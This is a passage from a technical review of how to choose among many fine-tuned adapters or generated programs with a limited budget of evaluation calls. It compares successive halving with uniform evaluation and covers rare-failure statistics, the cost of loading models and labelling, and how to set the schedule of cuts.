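The replays are the most direct evidence on shared items outside the studies of fine-tunes, because they hold everything else fixed. Adapters on one base model probably have at least as much in common as programs that all use one model, so sharing items should help them too. The benefit from informative items is harder to get, because rating the items uses part of the budget.

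### Halving as the last step of a search

Luo and colleagues' full method, EvalAlloc, spends few calls per program during the search and then runs halving over all the programs. Before this final selection it merges programs with identical code, a step that would also save calls in a collection of adapters with duplicates. It shuffles the 300 items once and works through them in the same order for everyone:

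| Round | Items covered so far | Programs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 120 | 8 |
| 4 | 300 | 1 |

With 80 programs and no earlier answers, these rounds would take 5,640 calls, or 23.5% of the full table. EvalAlloc needs fewer because it reuses the answers from the search and runs only the missing ones. Most programs already have 60 answers, so the first cut uses about 84 different items per program instead of 30.

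To measure how much this step helped, Luo and colleagues took the same ShinkaEvolve searches and instead picked the program with the highest predicted score. The average score on separate test items fell from 70.8% to 69.1%, and scores fell on all four benchmarks. This shows that more answers about the leading programs improved the choice, but not that halving was the best way to collect them. The final selection used about 3,900 extra calls per run, enough to give each of 80 programs about 49 more items, and no experiment tried dividing those calls evenly among the programs.

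The comparison with other complete methods needs more care. The table gives average test scores over the four benchmarks, with the calls used as a share of the full table:

| Method | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve | Calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores at any stage, last working program chosen | 50.4% | 59.1% | none |
| No scores during the search, halving at the end | 67.8% | 64.0% | 22% to 23% |
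| Every program tested on a random half of the items | 69.1% | 68.9% | 42% to 49% |
| Every program tested on all items | 69.7% | 70.9% | 84% to 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 72.3% | 44% to 46% |

In the second row's runs, the language model wrote all its programs without seeing any scores, so halving chose from a weaker pool than the methods below it did. The comparison with those methods, which halving appears to lose, therefore doesn't test selection rules. A direct test would apply halving and uniform evaluation to the same programs with the same number of calls. The first two rows do suggest that halving can find a good program in a pool that nobody has tested, and someone with a folder of unknown adapters is in the same position.

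On two of the benchmarks, Luo and colleagues also compared halving with each search system's own selection rule on the same pools. Halving helped a lot when the search had used no scores. It helped less, and less consistently, when the search had used half the items, and hardly at all when every program already had answers for all the items. The system's own rule made no extra calls, so this comparison also can't separate the benefit of halving from the benefit of more data.

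The table has three seeds per setting, so small differences in it are weak evidence. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, EvalAlloc's scores with ShinkaEvolve had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across seeds. Its average over the four benchmarks has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so its 1.1-point lead over full evaluation could easily be luck. The evidence that EvalAlloc saves calls is much stronger.

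The number of calls was also an imperfect measure of computation. On ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used about 52% of the calls that full evaluation actually made, but about 65% of the tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Better programs tended to use more tokens per item, and informative items tended to require more tokens. On AdaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 47% of the calls and 45% of the tokens, partly because one of the full-evaluation runs was unusually long. Adapters on one base model need about the same computation per token, but they can differ in how much they write. If the strongest adapters give the longest answers, halving will save a smaller share of the computation than of the calls.

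### Where the results agree, and what beats plain halving

Moss et al. and Zhou et al. both found that moving calls away from weak candidates beats spreading them evenly. They also expect the largest savings when only a few candidates are near the top, which matches the theory. Because the results agree across sentiment models, whole language models and prompts, halving's lead on public fine-tunes is less likely to come from some peculiarity of those collections. None of these experiments combined a validation set as small as 200 items, right-or-wrong scores and dozens of closely matched candidates.

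Few studies directly show a method beating plain halving, because most studies of the alternatives left halving out. The two clearest cases come from public fine-tunes, where UCB-E was slightly ahead at the largest budget and halving with a longer first round was ahead by an uncertain margin. The low-rank methods beat UCB-E, but this doesn't establish that they would beat halving, because those comparisons used different candidates and much longer benchmarks, and PULSE also had thousands of older models' answers to learn from. EvalAlloc keeps halving's rounds of cuts and adds predictions and saved answers, so its results are better evidence for improving the scores that halving uses than for replacing halving.

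## When does an early cut go wrong, and how should the schedule be set?

Most of these experiments scored each candidate by a single average and counted every call equally. A team choosing an adapter for real use may care about faults that barely change the average, so an early cut can remove the wrong candidates. The team may also spend time and money on loading models, waiting and labelling, so an early cut that reduces calls can save nothing overall.

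### Failures too rare for the first round

Suppose one adapter gives a dangerous answer on 1% of inputs and another never does. On 16 random items, the faulty adapter has an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of showing no failure at all. The first cut of standard halving therefore usually treats the two alike. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a paper on the statistics of rare events, gives the number of clean items needed to rule out a failure rate of r with a 5% risk of error:

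n = log(0.05) / log(1 − r), rounded up.

For a rate of 1% this is 299 items, which is more than the whole validation set.

| Random items | Chance that a 1% failure never appears | Highest failure rate still plausible after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 17% |
| 62 | 54% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% |

*SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records match a query, uses the same reasoning for samples with no matches. Such a sample sets an upper limit on the match rate but does not prove that the rate is zero. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) shows how easily an empty sample can mislead. The study made a model's tools fail at random, at several rates, some of them 0.1% or lower. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 sets of 50 trials contained a failure, because 50 trials were too few.

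Comparing two faulty adapters is even harder. If their failures are unrelated, each adapter needs about 390 items for the difference between failure rates of 1% and 3% to equal two standard errors.

Uniform evaluation has this problem too. It would miss the 1% failure 37% of the time, compared with 13% for halving, which tests its finalists on all 200 items. If the failure is no worse than any other wrong answer, it lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Missing it matters when the failure is severe and the adapter will handle many requests, because a 1% rate means 10,000 failures in a million answers.

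Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call direct sampling highly inefficient for rare failures. Their method repeatedly moves the sampling budget towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. A team comparing adapters can more simply write items that provoke the failure. If these raise its rate from 1% to 20%, 14 items are enough to expose it 95% of the time. The team should keep these items out of the ordinary average because they do not represent normal use.

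### Specialists in a mixed task

Suppose 20 of the 200 validation items are about contracts. A specialist adapter gets 95% of those right and 70% of the rest, for a true score of 72.5%. Each rival gets 50% and 71%, for a true score of 68.9%. A random draw of 16 items contains no contract items 17% of the time, and every rival then has a higher expected score than the specialist.

Drawing the same share of each kind of item prevents this, but 16 items would still include only one or two about contracts. The specialist's 45-point lead on contracts equals two standard errors with about six contract items, which a first round of 62 items would include.

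If the team can send different requests to different adapters, it should run a separate selection for each kind of request, or keep the best few adapters for each kind, rather than cut by overall average. An adapter's label can't safely replace testing. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), an adapter trained for medicine scored 75.0% on 500 medical questions, while one trained for finance scored 75.4%. Each score had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test gave no evidence that the medical adapter was better at medical questions.

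### More than one criterion

A candidate that the first cut removes for low accuracy never gets a safety score, and accuracy is a poor predictor of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the effect of LoRA fine-tuning on safety varied with the model and the training data. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning a small set of weights could preserve, improve or damage safety.

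How much this matters depends on how common unsafe adapters are. Suppose safety is unrelated to accuracy and halving produces eight finalists. If 32 of the 64 adapters are unsafe, the chance that all eight finalists are unsafe is about 0.2%, so the team can leave safety tests to the end. If 58 are unsafe, the chance is 43%, and screening all 64 adapters first is worth the extra calls. Twelve safety prompts per adapter take 768 calls and catch about 99% of the adapters that fail on 30% of such prompts.

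When no criterion has a fixed minimum, the team needs some way to trade one against another. A weighted sum is the obvious choice, but it can discard good compromises. Take three adapters scored on accuracy and safety:

| Adapter | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
| C | 69 | 69 |

Whatever the weights, A or B gets a weighted average of at least 70, so C always loses, even though it is the only adapter that scores above 65 on both criteria. In *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) avoid this by selecting from the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every criterion. All three adapters are on it. On tasks in network design, fairness and language modelling, their front-based versions of halving consistently did better than weighted sums, which were sometimes no better than random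 search.

Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, compared elimination with uniform evaluation for finding the whole front among 14 language model configurations. At the largest budget, elimination got the front wrong in 0.4% of runs on school mathematics questions, compared with 2.6% for uniform evaluation. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the error rates were 14.8% and 27.0%. Uniform evaluation was competitive at the smallest budgets. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it doesn't make early decisions based on noisy scores.

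### Evidence that noise can undo early elimination

The strongest warning about early cuts comes from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices ("clients") train a shared model without handing over their data. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, compared four ways of finding good training settings on four datasets. Random search trained 16 configurations in full and picked the best, while Hyperband and a hybrid of it called BOHB dropped weak configurations early. On each dataset, one of these two early-cutting methods had the lowest error when every validation client reported exact scores, but that same method had the highest error when only 1% of clients reported and noise was added to their scores for privacy.

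This noise differs from that of item sampling because one client's examples resemble each other, so a sample of clients is less varied than an equally large sample of items. On one of the image datasets, 1% of the clients was a single client. Some configurations there made no errors for a few clients but did badly overall. Sampling clients did less harm after Kuo and colleagues mixed the clients' data.

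The privacy noise is a random number that the system adds to each score to hide any one client's contribution. At a cut, its scale is

2 × number of rounds × number of survivors / (ε × number of clients),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With five rounds, 32 survivors, one client and the ε of 100 that Kuo and colleagues used, the scale is 3.2, on scores that run from 0 to 1. With 100 clients it is 0.032. Adding rounds therefore makes every score noisier, which does not happen with ordinary validation items. The configurations were also only partly trained at the early cuts.

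The experiment suggests caution with halving when a team's items come from a few customers, or when the scores have some added source of error, but it does not predict that halving will fail on finished adapters. Kuo and colleagues recommend simple methods under heavy noise, and found that about 100 clients were enough without privacy noise. Uniform evaluation can also miss the best configurations. *DP-Hype* (2025) considered giving each configuration its own group of clients, with no early cuts, and found the scores too variable for the best configurations to win reliably, even without privacy noise.

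A later test used noise closer to item sampling. Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, applied early stopping to cross-validation, in which each split of the data is called a fold. They tried two rules for abandoning a configuration partway through:

- The aggressive rule stops when the average so far is no better than the leader's average.
- The forgiving rule stops only when that average is no better than the leader's worst single fold.

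Each rule ran for an hour on each of 36 datasets, with two kinds of model and three different numbers of folds. The aggressive rule failed to match the best validation score found without early stopping on 12 to 21 datasets, compared with 0 to 6 for the forgiving rule. For one kind of model, the aggressive rule rejected the best configuration after its first fold in about 40% of cases, though the improvements in validation score for that kind of model did not carry over to test data. The comparison still supports leaving a margin for noise at an early cut, for example by making the first round longer.

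### What a round really costs

Halving returns to its surviving candidates in every round. If the machine can hold only one full model at a time, it has to load the survivors again each time. Suppose loading takes 60 seconds and a call takes 0.05 seconds:

| Procedure for 64 models | Loads | Calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving with a long first round | 120 | 6,392 | 125 minutes |
| One cut to 16 | 80 | 6,368 | 85 minutes |
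| Uniform evaluation on 100 items | 64 | 6,400 | 69 minutes |
| Uniform evaluation on all 200 items | 64 | 12,800 | 75 minutes |

Here the full table takes 50 minutes less than halving and gives more information. Halving with a long first round makes 56 more loads than the full table but 6,408 fewer calls, so the full table is faster whenever one load takes longer than about 114 calls.

Adapters rarely come near that limit. Kliukovkin describes serving systems that keep all adapters in main memory and mix different adapters in one batch. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) reports a median delay of 68 milliseconds for an adapter that was not ready, or 22 milliseconds if the system fetched it in advance. At 68 milliseconds each, the 56 extra loads take about four seconds. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) studies an image-generation service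 where loading averaged 4.4 seconds, but a request took 23.6 seconds even without an adapter.

The time spent waiting for each round to finish can matter more. If people grade the answers and each batch takes a day, a schedule with three cuts takes four days, compared with one day for uniform evaluation. Schmucker and colleagues promote candidates before all of them have finished a round, so that machines don't sit idle at the end of it.

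Some candidates may also cost more per call than others. Suppose 8 of the 64 adapters write long explanations that cost ten times as much as a short answer, and these 8 become the finalists. Halving with a long first round then costs as much as 20,792 short answers, while uniform evaluation on 100 items costs as much as 13,600, although both make about 6,400 calls. For the price of halving, uniform evaluation could test every adapter on 152 items. Xue and colleagues handle unequal costs by dividing each round's budget by the combined cost of running all the survivors on one item, which gives the number of items for that round. Every survivor still answers the same number of items, and the round stays within its budget.

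Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, choose each batch by weighing the information it might provide against its price. Their method often found a configuration close to the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation. It stops automatically when further testing no longer seems worth the price. However, the user has to decide how much a point of accuracy is worth, and the prices were per-model averages that ignored differences in answer length between items.

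Halving saves little when human labels are the main expense, because an answer key costs the same however many candidates use it. Suppose a specialist charges $5 to label an item and a model call costs a tenth of a cent. Labelling 200 items costs $1,000, and running all 64 adapters on them costs $12.80, of which halving would save about $6. If a person has to grade every answer separately, the grading cost rises with the number of calls, and halving saves half of it.

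When labels are the main expense, it is better to label fewer items than to test fewer candidates, as Select-LLM does. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, also chose items by how far the candidates agreed, and reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, report labelling savings of up to 94% over their strongest baseline. Both studies concern classifiers, and agreement is easier to define for categories than for free text.

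### When uniform evaluation is the better choice

Evaluating four candidates on 200 items each takes only 800 calls, so there is little reason to cut any of them early. The same is true of 64 adapters if the validation set has only 100 items, because 6,400 calls then cover every adapter on every item.

Uniform evaluation is also right when the team needs comparable scores for every adapter, for example to compare training recipes, publish a ranking, keep a backup or combine several adapters. Halving scores the eliminated adapters on few items, and those scores are too low on average. Uniform evaluation also has a better error rate against equally good rivals, but this is a weaker reason to use it because it helps only at much larger budgets.

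### Setting the schedule

A team with the 64 adapters can start with a pilot. It shuffles the 200 items once, keeping the kinds of item in proportion, and runs every adapter on the first 20. This takes 1,280 calls, and none are wasted because the answers count towards the first round. The pilot gives a rough estimate of s, the standard deviation of the adapters' true scores:

s² = variance of the adapters' averages − v / 20,

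where v is the variance of a single answer after subtracting the effects of the adapter and the item. Suppose the adapters average 65% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Then v is about 0.114, and v / 20 is 57 in squared percentage points. If the adapters' averages have a standard deviation of 9 points, s² is 81 − 57 = 24, so s is about 5 points. This is only a rough figure. With 64 adapters and 20 items, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 7 points, so the schedule should also work for a smaller spread.

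Next, the team calculates how likely the best adapter is to survive a cut. If true scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average 2.34 × s above the mean. After m shared items, its chance of surviving is about

Φ((2.34 × s − k × √(s² + v/m)) / √(v/m)),

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier. The value of k depends on how many of the original 64 remain after the cut: 0 for 32, 0.67 for 16 and 1.15 for 8. The schedules considered earlier compare as follows:

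| Schedule | Items before each cut | Survival at each cut if s is 5 | Survival at each cut if s is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard halving | 16, 49, 115 | 92%, 93%, 94% | 80%, 75%, 74% |
| Halving with a long first round | 62, 95, 161 | 99.7%, 99%, 97% | 95%, 87%, 82% |
| One cut to 16 | 66 | 96% | 80% |
| One cut to 8 | 85 | 89% | 67% |

The cuts reuse some of the same answers, so the best adapter is more likely to survive all of them than you would estimate by adding up the risk of losing it at each cut. A single cut to 16 is about as safe as three cuts with a long first round, and it requires only one wait. That cut needs about 60 items to have a 95% chance of keeping the best adapter when s is 5.

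The whole budget could then go as follows:

1. Run all 64 adapters on the first 62 items, including the pilot's 20. This takes 3,968 calls.
2. Keep the 16 with the highest averages and run them on the other 138 items, for 2,208 calls.
3. Rank the 16 by their averages over all 200 items, and use the last 224 calls to give each of the top four 56 items that test for dangerous failures.

The team picks the highest-ranked adapter that passes the last step. Any figure for its accuracy in use should come from fresh items.

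Under the same assumptions, uniform evaluation on 100 shared items has an expected shortfall of about 2.0 points. A full table still has a shortfall of 1.1, and no schedule that uses only part of the table can do better on average. Early elimination can therefore gain at most 0.9 points over uniform evaluation here, so a team loses little by skipping it if cutting is awkward for any of the reasons above.

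Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, so the last check is to replay each schedule on a full table saved from an earlier set of adapters. The replay should include uniform evaluation with the same shared items and total budget. The team should measure the shortfall on a separate set of saved answers. A team with no suitable table can simulate one from the pilot's estimates, but the simulation will repeat any mistake in them.
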